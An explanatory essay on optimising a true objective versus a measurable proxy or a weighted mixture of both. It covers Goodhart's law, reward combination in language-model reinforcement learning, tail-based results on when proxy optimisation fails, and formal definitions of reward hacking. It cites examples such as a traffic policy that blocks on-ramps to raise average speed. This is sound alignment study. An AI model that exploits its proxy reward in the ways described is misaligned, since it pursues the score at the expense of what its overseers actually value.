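# Optimising a True Objective, a Proxy, or a Mixture of Both

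## What is a true objective, what is a proxy, and what is a mixture of the two?

An optimiser is a process that searches a set of options for one that scores highly under some function. The options may be moves in a game, layouts for a factory, or settings of the billions of numbers inside a language model. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, treats most optimisation as a variant of this pattern. People often cannot directly score what they want from an optimiser, so they score something else. For example, schools that care about education measure test scores, and governments that care about welfare measure GDP.

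The true objective, V, measures what people actually value in the outcome, whether or not anyone can write it down. The proxy, P, is a measurable stand-in that the optimiser works on instead. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth distinguishes several ways P can fall short of V. It can leave features out, as step count leaves out most of what makes a person healthy. It can cover the right features but combine them too simply, for instance by giving two quantities equal weight because nobody knows the proper weights. Or it can measure something nobody cares about, which people use because it tends to correlate with V.

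How much the difference matters depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how far a search or training process raises its score from the starting point. Thousands of training steps apply far more pressure than picking the better of two drafts. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Most people now know a looser version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note that Campbell's law, a similar claim about social indicators, arguably came first. They define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. For comparing optimisers, it is more useful to track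 V itself and say that a Goodhart effect occurs when V stops rising, or falls, as P rises.

Now suppose the optimiser has some access to V after all. The obvious thing to do is to add the two measures up:

λV + (1 − λ)P

The mixture weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The optimiser uses only the true objective at λ = 1, only the proxy at λ = 0, and a mixture of the two at values in between. But people use "mixture" for at least four different arrangements, and these lead to different outcomes.

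### Four readings of "mixture"

Taken literally, the formula describes one objective. Every option gets a single number, and an option that does fairly well on both measures can score higher than an option that does very well on only one.

An agent might instead alternate, acting on V some of the time and on P the rest. In training, V would score some episodes and P the others, where an episode is one attempt at a task, from prompt to finished answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a real example, the recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which mixes training on automatically checked answers with training on a learned model of human preferences.

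The weights can also express belief. Someone unsure whether V or P is the correct account of what people value might put probability λ on V and maximise expected value. The arithmetic is the same as for the literal sum, but λ now has to be based on evidence, and V is, strictly, only a candidate for the true objective.

Finally, one agent may contain several motives. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a system that aims to save the world and creates a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money. What such a system does depends on which part is more capable and which part the situation activates, not on a formula. The weight λ in the training reward does not fix the strength of any motive, and experiments are needed to find out whether training on a mixture produces a matching mixture of motives.

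A small example separates the literal sum from alternation. An optimiser must choose one of three options:

| Option | V | P | Equal sum (λ = ½) | Equal sum after multiplying P by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 38.5 |

With equal weights, maximising the sum selects C, so people get V = 7. If a fair coin decides whether a pure V optimiser or a pure P optimiser makes the choice, the result is A half the time and B half the time, never C, and V averages 5. Both arrangements are "half true, half proxy". But the sum can also give a lower V than the coin's average. If C had V = 4 and P = 7, maximising the equal sum would still select it, at 5.5 against 5, and people would get V = 4.

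When each measure scores a share of the training episodes, the result depends on whether the model can tell which one will score its output. If it can't, the average reward for each option is exactly the equal sum, and C is the best thing to learn. If it can, for example because one scorer is used for maths questions and the other for poem requests, it can learn to produce A for one scorer and B for the other, and the average falls back to 5.

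### The weight means nothing without a common scale

If P is multiplied by 10, a pure proxy optimiser still ranks B first, then C, then A. But the equal sum now picks B, which scores 50 against 38.5, and V drops from 7 to 0. Any multiplier above 7/3 has this effect. With a multiplier of 10, restoring the old ranking would require raising λ from 1/2 to 10/11.

Ordinary decision theory does not determine which of these scales is right. As Neth points out, a utility function is normally unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant does not change the preferences it represents. Adding a constant to P also leaves the preferences represented by the sum unchanged, but multiplying P by a positive number can change them. So "half the weight is on the true objective" has no definite meaning until somebody has put V and P on a shared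 scale, which means deciding how much P is worth giving up for one unit of V.

A convention can fill the gap, such as rescaling both measures to run from 0 to 10, but the exchange rate then depends on which extreme options happen to be on the list. The coin toss avoids this problem because neither pure optimiser compares V with P, so it gives V = 5 in any units.

### How training puts a mixture into practice

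Reinforcement learning searches over policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action. For a language model, the policy gives the probability of each response to a prompt. A reward is a number that scores a response, and the expected return is the average total reward the policy receives.

Policy-gradient methods raise that average by sampling responses from the model, rating them with a scorer, and adjusting the model's parameters. Lambert writes the adjustment as the direction in parameter space that makes a response more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the response was. The response becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. This number is usually the advantage, which is how much better the response scored than the average for its prompt. Many recipes also subtract a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the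 model's distribution over responses has moved from the starting model's.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, estimates the advantage by comparing responses to the same prompt. It samples a group of them, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

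Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the good response gets an advantage of 1.5 and each of the others gets −0.5. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying the whole reward by 10 changes nothing. The relative scale of the components still matters, because the rewards are usually added first and the total normalised afterwards. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, points out that high-variance components can then dominate the total even when the designers meant several components to count. For example, if options A, B and C form one group, the equal sum gives them advantages of −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, so training favours C. If P is multiplied by 10, the advantages become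 −1.12, 0.81 and 0.31, and training favours B.

Adding the rewards before normalising them also loses information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other response passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same. The paper's alternative is to normalise each reward separately within the group and then add the results. With equal weights, this gives A, B and C values of −0.13, −0.13 and 0.26 before a final rescaling across the batch, whatever the units of P.

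This is also a convention. It treats one standard deviation of V as equal to one standard deviation of P within each prompt, and when all the responses to a prompt have the same V, only P distinguishes them. Liu and colleagues also found that when one objective is much easier than another, the model often maximises the easier one regardless of the weights, a problem unrelated to units. One remedy is to give the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. They report that this works better, but the combined objective is then no longer a weighted sum.

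Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, avoid combining rewards, calling reward weights an "unreliable interface" for controlling trade-offs. They instead train a policy for each reward, plus one that captures failures of every kind, and combine the policies' next-token scores when the model is in use. Their derivation shows that this is closer to the sum than to the coin toss. Under a KL penalty, and leaving the failure policy aside, the ideal policy for a weighted sum of rewards is a weighted product of the ideal policies for each reward.

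Suppose the starting policy picks options A, B and C equally often, and the KL penalty has strength 1. The ideal policy for V then picks A about 95% of the time and C about 5%, while the ideal policy for P picks B about 95% of the time and C about 5%. Choosing between the two policies by coin toss yields C about 5% of the time. Multiplying them with equal weights yields C about 79% of the time, because the policy for V nearly rules out B and the policy for P nearly rules out A. In this ideal case, the product also shares the sum's weakness that changing the units of P changes the result.

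### The goal, the written objective and the loss

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that no realistic training process is given V to optimise, although the discussion so far has assumed that an optimiser could be. The paper distinguishes the goal developers have in mind, which is V; the objective they write down as an explicit mathematical function; and the loss the training algorithm minimises, which is that function's value on a finite set of data.

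The first half of their argument concerns the step from the written objective to the trained model. Many people in machine learning assume that training yields a model that satisfies its objective, which Maier and colleagues call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. It would hold only if three errors were all zero, and in practice none of them is. Approximation error arises because a network of limited size cannot represent every function. Estimation error arises because the data are finite and often biased. For example, a vision model may learn to associate leafy backgrounds with insects and then miss an insect on a bare surface. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it reaches the best available solution.

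The other half concerns the step from the goal to the written objective. The loss is at best a proxy for the goal, because training needs an explicit function, while human preferences are vague and depend on context. People's choices also violate the consistency conditions that a utility function requires, so even one person may not have a coherent V to write down. Learning a reward model from human judgements does not solve this, because the reward model is itself a trained model with the same three errors.

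That is hard to dispute, but it shows only that the gap exists, not that it is harmful. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. To support this, they need to show that the gap becomes harmful under strong optimisation, and they rely on mathematical results that, as they acknowledge, cover only specific families of probability distributions.

If the argument is right, λ = 1 never strictly occurs in training, but experimenters can study it by stipulating what counts as V. They can treat a strong scorer as V, calling it the gold reward, and a weaker scorer as P, then track the gold reward while training the policy on the weaker scorer. They can also use an answer key as V. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, an automatic verifier gives a reward of 1 if a response matches the key and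 0 otherwise. Training directly on the gold reward or the key counts as the wholly true regime.

An answer key is close to a true objective if all anyone wants is a correct final answer, but it doesn't measure whether the reasoning was sound or readable. A gold reward for helpfulness is much further from being a true objective. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts by acknowledging that nobody has a universally good reward function for chatbots, and Lambert describes even the accuracy of a reward model as "a proxy for a proxy". Experiments with a gold reward can measure how the gold score changes while a model is trained on a different reward, but they don't show how far the gold reward itself is from what people value.

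## Is every imperfect proxy already a mixture?

If developers never have V to train on, every real training run has λ = 0. But a useful proxy usually rises when V rises, so optimising it could be seen as optimising a mixture that already contains some V, with a λ nobody chose. Any proxy P can be split this way, even one unrelated to V, because P = V + X if X is defined as P − V. A split is useful if it helps predict what happens to V as an optimiser pushes P up, and researchers have tried to find such splits using both geometry and probability.

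### Rewards as directions

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats rewards as vectors. In a task with finitely many states and actions, a reward function is a list of numbers, one for each action in each state. A policy's occupancy measure is a list of the same length that records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the policy's expected return.

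Some differences between rewards have no effect on which policy is better. Adding a constant to every option's reward is the case already met, and it makes no difference because the options' probabilities must sum to 1. Longer tasks have more constraints of this sort, because a policy's current actions affect which states it reaches later. Karwowski and colleagues therefore project each reward onto the directions in which policies can differ, and measure the angle θ between the two projections. This is the projected angle. Scaling both projections to length 1 gives

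P = cos θ · V + sin θ · W

where W is a reward of length 1 at right angles to V. At 60°, P is 0.5 of V plus 0.87 of W. Rescaling those weights to sum to 1 gives a λ of about 0.37.

An angle of zero means that V and P rank all policies the same way. The difference between two policies' occupancy measures, multiplied by the reward, is positive if the first policy is better and negative if the second is. If θ is zero, the projected P is a positive multiple of the projected V, so V and P always give the same sign. If θ is not zero, some direction raises P and lowers V. A policy that gives every action some probability can shift slightly in any available direction, so V and P disagree on at least one pair of policies. For a direction picked at random, the chance of disagreement is θ/180°, or one in three at 60°.

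Projection makes a large difference in the earlier choice between options A, B and C. As raw lists, V = (10, 0, 7) and P = (0, 10, 7) are about 71° apart, which suggests modest agreement. In a single choice, projecting means subtracting each list's average, which widens the angle to 154°. The coefficient on V is then about −0.90. So an imperfect proxy need not contain a positive share of V, even when C scores high on both measures.

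*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of measures that includes the projected angle, because ordinary distance between rewards is misleading. A tiny reward and its negative are very close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Scaling up a reward can move it far from the original without changing the ranking.

A limit on the angle also gives a guarantee. Suppose θ is at most 30° and an optimiser moves from one policy to another. Karwowski and colleagues prove that V cannot fall if P, scaled to length 1, rises by at least sin θ, here 0.5, per unit of distance between the occupancy measures. If P rises more slowly, some reward within 30° of P gets worse, and that reward could be V. (For their experiments they also build proxies by blending a true reward with a random one, which widens the angle as the true reward's share shrinks.)

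### Value plus error

The statistical version keeps P = V + X and treats V and X as random quantities across the available options. Suppose they are independent and normal, with mean zero and variances σV² and σX². What is the expected V of an option whose proxy score is p?

Try writing V as kP plus a remainder, and choose k so that the remainder is uncorrelated with P. The covariance of V and P is σV², because X is independent of V, and the variance of P is σV² + σX². So k must be σV²/(σV² + σX²). For jointly normal variables, uncorrelated means independent, so knowing P leaves the remainder's mean at zero. That gives

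E[V | P = p] = p · σV² / (σV² + σX²)

If V and the error X have equal standard deviations, an option that scores p = 4 has an expected V of 2. If X's standard deviation is twice V's, its variance is four times V's, so the expected V is 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 and the expected error is 3.2.

This is the same angle split, with the correlation ρ between V and P in place of cos θ. When V and the error have equal spreads, ρ ≈ 0.71, or 45°, and doubling the error's spread gives ρ ≈ 0.45, or 63°. The multiplier in the formula is ρ². *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper that compares AI with physics and economics, explicitly treats ρ² as a share, so that ρ² of any gain in the proxy is genuine and the remaining 1 − ρ² is "pure gaming". When an optimiser picks the best of N candidates, the gain in P grows roughly as √(2 ln N), so going from a thousand candidates to a million increases it by about 41%.

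"Gaming" is an odd word for picking the highest of N noisy scores. The wasted part does grow without limit, as the paper warns, but in this model V grows in the same proportion. The formula predicts how far the result will fall short of its score. Someone who can see only P should still choose the option with the highest P.

### How selection finds the error

*Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains why errors matter so much to a strong optimiser, starting with an example from auctions. If an item is worth $10 to everyone and each bidder bids $10 plus some noise, each bid is right on average, but the winner probably overestimated the item's value. Similarly, an agent that estimates the value of many actions and takes the one with the highest estimate has probably overestimated the value of that action.

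The problem gets worse when some estimates are noisier than others. In Arbital's example, five actions are worth $10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $2, and five are worth −$20 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is unbiased, but the highest estimate among the good actions will be about $12, and at least one bad action's estimate will exceed that about nine times in ten.

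Goodhart's curse, a term coined by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies this to a proxy for human values. The optimiser searches for options with high P, and P overstates V in a disproportionate number of them. This can happen even if the optimiser has no information about V and does not aim to reduce it. Searching more options gives it more chances to find a large overstatement, including among options for which the proxy's designers never checked it.

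One remedy is to discount each estimate according to its noise, as the normal formula does. If all the errors have the same spread, this discounts every estimate equally and leaves the choice unchanged. It would help in the ten-action example, where the estimates with a $100 spread should be discounted far more than the others. Arbital points out that this relies on correct figures for the noise, and that a wide search will then favour options for which those figures are wrong.

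The same article acknowledges that nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. It credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with the awkward case of correlated normal variables, where picking the highest P is still the best way to get high V.

### Thin and thick tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives conditions that apply when V and X are independent. Among other things, it models optimisation as keeping only the outcomes with P above a threshold t, then raising t without limit. The result depends on how quickly the probability of extreme values shrinks in the tails of the distributions.

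The first case is a light-tailed error X, such as a normal error, for which Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows. If V also has a finite mean and no upper bound, then E[V | P > t] tends to infinity.

To see why, pick any level c. An outcome with V below c passes the cut-off t only if X exceeds t − c, while an outcome with V above c + 1 passes whenever X exceeds the lower threshold t − c − 1. Because the tail is so thin, the probability of exceeding the lower threshold, divided by the probability of exceeding the higher one, grows without limit as t rises. The fraction of all outcomes with V above c + 1 stays fixed, so eventually nearly all the outcomes that pass have V of at least c. This holds for every c. For a standard normal error and a cut-off of 10, an outcome with V = 1 is about 15,000 times as likely to pass as one with V = 0.

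Heavy-tailed error gives the opposite result, under three conditions in addition to independence:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that for two independent copies of it, Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X > x) tends to 2.
- For some p > 1, tᵖ · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) tends to 0.

Then E[V | P ≥ t] tends to E[V], the average with no selection. Subexponential errors include lognormal and power-law ones. When the sum of two such errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is enormous, and rarely because both are fairly large.

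The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges:

- When V is moderate, X has to supply nearly all of t. Its tail is so flat there that slightly more V barely improves the odds. If Pr(X > x) = 1/x² and the cut-off is 100, having V = 1 instead of V = 0 makes passing only 2% likelier. The cut-off therefore leaves the distribution of V in this range almost unchanged.
- When V is very negative, the outcome is rare to start with and needs an even larger X.
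- When V and X are both fairly large, the outcome is much rarer than one in which X alone is huge.
- When V is large enough to reach t almost by itself, the outcome is too rare to matter, because V has the thinner tail.

That last range is why p has to exceed 1. Outcomes in that range have V near t, so they affect the average unless they are more than t times rarer than the huge errors. For example, if the error's tail shrinks like 1/x² and V's like 1/x^2.5, the error has the thicker tail, but average V still grows without limit.

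"Catastrophic" is also milder here than it sounds. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an earlier post by Kwa and Thomas, shows that if the error is independent of V, optimisation cannot lower V's average. For any fixed value x of X, the cut-off requires V to be at least t − x, and removing the lowest values of V can only raise its mean. The same holds after averaging over x. The worst outcome is therefore that optimisation achieves nothing, although Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty does not reliably prevent that.

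El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, track the correlation between V and P among the outcomes with the highest P as optimisation approaches the limit. They call the effect weak if the correlation falls to around zero, since further optimisation is then useless, and strong if it becomes negative, since further optimisation then does harm. A benign case is also possible, in which P becomes less and less informative among the top scorers but V still climbs towards its maximum.

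| V | Error X | Average V as selection on P gets harder | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising | Benign |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off | Weak |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average | Strong |

With exponential error, V stops at about 0.90 when the mean error is 0.1, but at about 0.58 when the mean error is 1. With power-law error, "harmful" means worse than stopping earlier, which is consistent with the proof that V never ends below average.

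The correlation across all options does not distinguish these cases. A proxy with ρ = 0.99 could belong to any row of the table, although it is 98% genuine under the share reading. For a bounded V and power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting more narrowly than about the top 14% of options is counter-productive at ρ = 0.99, and that safely selecting the top 1% would require ρ = 0.99995.

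### When the error depends on the value

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate it. Relaxing it even slightly can change the result. Let V be standard normal, and let the error be normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and has mean zero at every value of V, and the proxy is perfect for the best options. But hard selection no longer produces unlimited V. A very high P is much more likely to come from error than from V, so nearly all the selected options have V between −1 and 1. The paper says that average V tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, because the thin-tailed error still favours the highest V within that range, but both limits are finite. Removing the error from the good options made the outcome far worse because those options had needed large positive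 errors to reach the highest proxy scores.

Dependent error can also push V below its average, which independent error cannot do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which V has no lower bound and the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of V. Only the shape of the error changes, with a thicker tail where V is worse, so checking just its mean and variance would not reveal the problem. As the proxy score rises, terrible outcomes become more common and average V tends to minus infinity.

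Their simulation of a recommender system is less extreme and closer to practice. The proxy correctly estimates a user's underlying taste but underestimates how much past recommendations will shift what the user asks for. Over 100,000 randomly drawn algorithms, the correlation between proxy and true satisfaction was 0.8, but the algorithm with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539. This toy model shows that dependent errors can arise when an algorithm changes the user and the proxy underestimates the change.

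### A share relative to what?

Even the correlation of 0.8 depends on how the algorithms are drawn. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this dependence into its definition, which measures a proxy's correlation with the true reward under a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour or a model before reinforcement learning. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. Training on speed produces a policy that blocks the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The correlation breaks down because the new policy visits situations that the base policy almost never reached.

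The small example shows the same thing if we add an option D with V = 0 and P = 0. If the base policy picks C and D 45% of the time each, and A and B 5% each, the correlation between V and P is 0.64. If it picks all four equally often, the correlation is −0.30. The options and their scores don't change, so in both cases always choosing the highest P means choosing B, where V is 0.

Other ways of comparing rewards have the same dependence. Skalse and colleagues note that an earlier measure, EPIC, requires choosing a distribution over states and actions, and that their own measures depend on how the environment responds to actions. Changing the environment changes which differences between policies are possible, so it can also change the projected angle. Even with everything else fixed, "the share" can be defined in several ways. At 60°, the coefficient on V is 0.5, the weight after rescaling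 is 0.37, and the share of variance is 0.25.

None of this makes the split useless, provided the optimiser stays near the distribution that defines it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in V ≥ (1/r) · (gain in P − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

where both gains are in base-policy standard deviations. The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy has moved: it is the average, over the new policy's choices, of how many times likelier the new policy makes them, minus one. The reasoning is the angle split once more. P is r parts V and √(1 − r²) parts W, and W cannot gain more than √χ², so any further gain in P must come from V. With the base policy that mostly picks C and D, switching to C every time guarantees a gain in V of at least 0.08 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 0.90. Switching to B every time raises P by more, but B was rare under the base policy, so the bound falls well below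 zero and guarantees nothing.

A positive share is also no evidence that the optimiser cares about V. The decomposition works for any reference reward, not only the true one. Suppose three rewards lie in a plane, with V 60° to one side of P and another reward, U, 80° to the other side. P contains 0.5 of V and 0.17 of U, although V and U are 140° apart and mostly conflict. If a positive share meant that the optimiser cared about a reward, an optimiser of P would care about V, U and countless others.

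A better test is to change V and keep P the same. If people come to value something different, the objective λV + (1 − λ)P changes whenever λ is above zero, so its optimiser may choose differently. An optimiser of P alone chooses as before, however strongly P and V were correlated.

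## When does following the proxy alone make things worse?

By definition, an ideal optimiser of P can never achieve more V than an ideal optimiser of V with the same options, though optimising P may still do a lot of good. People who cite Goodhart's law usually mean the stronger claim that pushing P hard enough eventually makes V fall. Stuart Armstrong, in the forum post *The reverse Goodhart problem*, points out that people often conflate the two claims, although the stronger one is false for some pairs of V and P.

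In an example from Neth, people value two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty, and the true objective is V = x + y. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is P = x. Limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20, and neither feature can go below 0. The best achievable V is about 6.64, with both features at about 3.32. Maximising P instead pushes x to about 4.25 and y to 0, so V is about 4.25.

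Whether that counts as worse depends on the starting point. The table assumes the optimiser uses up any spare resources before trading y for x.

| Start (x, y) | V at the start | Highest V on the way | V at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

V rises and then falls from both starts, so both show a Goodhart effect, but only the optimiser that starts at (3, 3) ends with a lower V than it started with. Neth calls the shortfall from the best achievable V, here 2.40, the ideal proxy loss. The actual proxy loss is the drop in V from the starting point, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). The ideal loss measures how much it would be worth giving up to learn V and maximise it instead.

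Armstrong argues that V need not fall as P rises. For any V that does fall, the function V′ = 2P − V rises more than twice as fast as P. In Neth's example, V′ = x − y, which represents the values of someone who likes x and dislikes y. Maximising x gives that person the best available outcome. P and the resource limit are the same for V and V′, so expecting a fall requires knowing something about how V relates to P.

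Commenters replied that V′ was defined after the fact to contain P. People usually choose a proxy because it correlated with V in the past, but that alone is no reason to expect the correlation to survive hard optimisation. This explains why V might stop rising, as it did with thick-tailed errors. A fall below the starting point needs a further cause, such as competition for resources.

### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

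Neth's example is a case of a general model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020). The state of the world is a list of features, and V rises whenever any of them rises. Each feature has a floor, the lowest value it can take. Raising any feature uses more of a shared resource, which has a fixed limit. P rises with every feature it covers, but it leaves out at least one.

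If optimising P settles on a final state, every feature that P omits is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would leave P unchanged and free up resources, which the optimiser could use to increase a feature that P covers. That would raise P, so the state would not have been optimal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. V is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their squares can add up to at most 100, so V is highest, at 20, when each feature is 5. If P includes only revenue and engagement quality, those two end at about 7.1 each and the others at 0, so V is about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, the feed starts with high diversity and well-being. V rises at first, then falls, and it ends below its starting value whichever two features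 P includes.

The argument relies on every omitted feature competing for the same resources. A feature need not fall if maintaining it takes none of those resources, or if it rises automatically with the measured features. Neth adds that an optimiser may lack control over some features, though it would be unwise to count on that.

### From the floor to a loss

Having every omitted feature at its floor may do little harm if the floors are acceptable or the features matter little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called compactness. Ignoring the floors, the set of states that respect the cost limit and have V of at least u must be closed and bounded for every level u. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction either breaks the cost limit or pushes V below u.

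They prove that compactness is equivalent to unlimited losses in this sense: for every u, every proxy of this kind and every omitted feature, optimising P eventually brings V down to u or lower, provided that feature's floor is low enough. The proof that compactness leads to these losses reuses the earlier swap. Compactness guarantees that, among the states with V of at least u, one has the highest P. Lowering the omitted feature slightly from that state frees resources to raise a measured one, which makes P higher than in any state with V of at least u. An optimiser that keeps raising P must therefore eventually bring V below u.

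In Neth's example, lowering y's floor from 0 to −10 would let x rise by only 0.07, but V would end at −5.68 instead of 4.25. Raising x reduces y by more and more as x grows. At (4, 2), a small increase in x lowers y by four times as much, and at (4.25, 0) it lowers y by nineteen times as much. Compactness tends to hold when features become less valuable or harder to increase as they grow.

Neth objects that the theorem describes what would happen if the floors were low enough, and they may not be. Compactness holds in the example wherever the optimiser starts, but from (2, 2) the floor at 0 stops the decline while V is still above 4. (A floor of −0.3 would have been too low, since V would then end at 3.96.)

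The other objection is that requiring compactness excludes any V with a lower limit. If we replace V with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), all states rank as before, but V always lies between 0 and 1. Every state within the cost limit then has V of at least 0. If we ignore the floor on y, this set of states is unbounded because y can fall forever, so compactness fails. But following P from (3, 3) still lowers V, from 0.998 to 0.986.

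Both objections are sound, but neither refutes the theorem. Compactness is the right condition for unlimited losses. Someone deciding whether to follow a proxy needs to know about smaller losses, and Neth offers two conditions for those.

Minimal Balance requires at least one omitted feature to be above its floor whenever V is at its maximum. Maximising P puts every omitted feature at its floor, so V cannot reach its maximum. This guarantees an ideal proxy loss but not an actual one, as the start at (2, 2) shows.

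Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its floor at the start, and that every achievable state with that feature at its floor is worse than the start. When this condition holds, following P to the end must leave V lower than it began. It holds at (3, 3), because no achievable state with y = 0 has V above 4.25, which is lower than V at the start. It fails at (2, 2). The condition depends only on how V ranks states, so these results are the same for the version of V that lies between 0 and 1.

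Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion because, once the omitted features are certain to reach their floors, the condition is just that this outcome is worse than the status quo. Still, it replaces a question about how bad the world could possibly get with one that people can try to answer. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. If no number of extra papers could make up for the papers having no significance at all, the department will eventually end up worse off than when it started, although we can't tell from the condition how soon.

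### Proxies with too little information

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a loss without assuming that P omits any feature. Their optimiser knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected P, where P scores only outcomes. They prove that expected V can stay above a chosen safety threshold only if

information in P about V ≥ D / a

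Here a is the greatest chance that a capable optimiser could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips. One lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold, and the other with a probability slightly above the V that comes from optimising an arbitrary reward. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is also one in a thousand, P must contain at least 2,300 bits about V.

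Dividing by a makes the requirement large because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, and so has to specify a safe outcome in P for each contingency. For a coding agent whose outcomes are long records of future events, Marklund and colleagues suggest this could mean specifying millions or billions of outcomes, each perhaps terabytes long.

The proof assumes that the V of each outcome is independent of the V of every other. An extension allows groups of outcomes with identical V, but the groups must still be independent of each other. Human preferences are far more regular than either version assumes, so the real requirement could be much smaller.

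The same paper proves that limited optimisation can help, a result it calls Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however few bits P may contain, optimising some P raises V above its starting level if a KL penalty keeps the optimiser close enough to where it began. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, not that a particular proxy will help.

### Changing the proxy in time

V often rises before it falls, so people could try to replace the proxy before it does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this by letting a person change P, or switch the optimiser off, at regular intervals. In the worst case these interventions achieve nothing, because the optimiser could destroy a huge amount of a feature that P omits for a tiny gain in P. The only safe response would then be to switch it off immediately.

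They therefore assume that the optimiser wastes nothing, so it lowers a feature omitted from P only to free resources for raising P. They define a feature's sensitivity as the change in V per unit of resources used on it. If P covers the most sensitive features, any efficient step that raises P also raises V, provided the step is small enough.

At (4, 2), y is four times as sensitive as x. Changing the proxy from x to y makes the optimiser trade x back for y, and V climbs from 6 towards 6.64. But if the new proxy stays in place after the features become equal, the optimiser carries on to (0, 4.25) and V falls to 4.25. The guarantee therefore requires the optimiser to move slowly compared with the interval between updates.

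Another remedy is to hold every omitted feature constant. Then, if P values the measured features as V does, P can't rise without V rising by the same amount. Combining the two remedies works best in theory. If P always covers just the most and least sensitive features while all the others stay fixed, V converges to its best achievable value.

Neth replies that choosing these proxies requires measuring every feature and its effect on V, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth's less demanding suggestion, "chill optimization", is to stop optimising the proxy when V starts falling and then build a better one. This requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse, but even that can be hard to judge, because harm may arrive late and V may fall for reasons unrelated to the optimiser.

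*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support for stopping at the first decline. It proves that, under certain conditions, average V has at most one turning point in a family of policies where a single setting controls the pressure on P. So if average V has risen and then started to fall, more pressure will not raise it again.

### Proxies that can never mislead

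A designer might instead look for a proxy that never needs replacing because increasing P never lowers V. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this property formally. V and P are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that π has the higher expected P and π′ has the higher expected V. Otherwise, they are unhackable. An unhackable P can still give equal scores to policies that V ranks differently.

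Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. V gives one point for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much under V. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. If it scores one set of rooms higher than another, the first set has at least one more point from those two rooms. The kitchen can add at most one point to the second set, so V never scores the first set lower.

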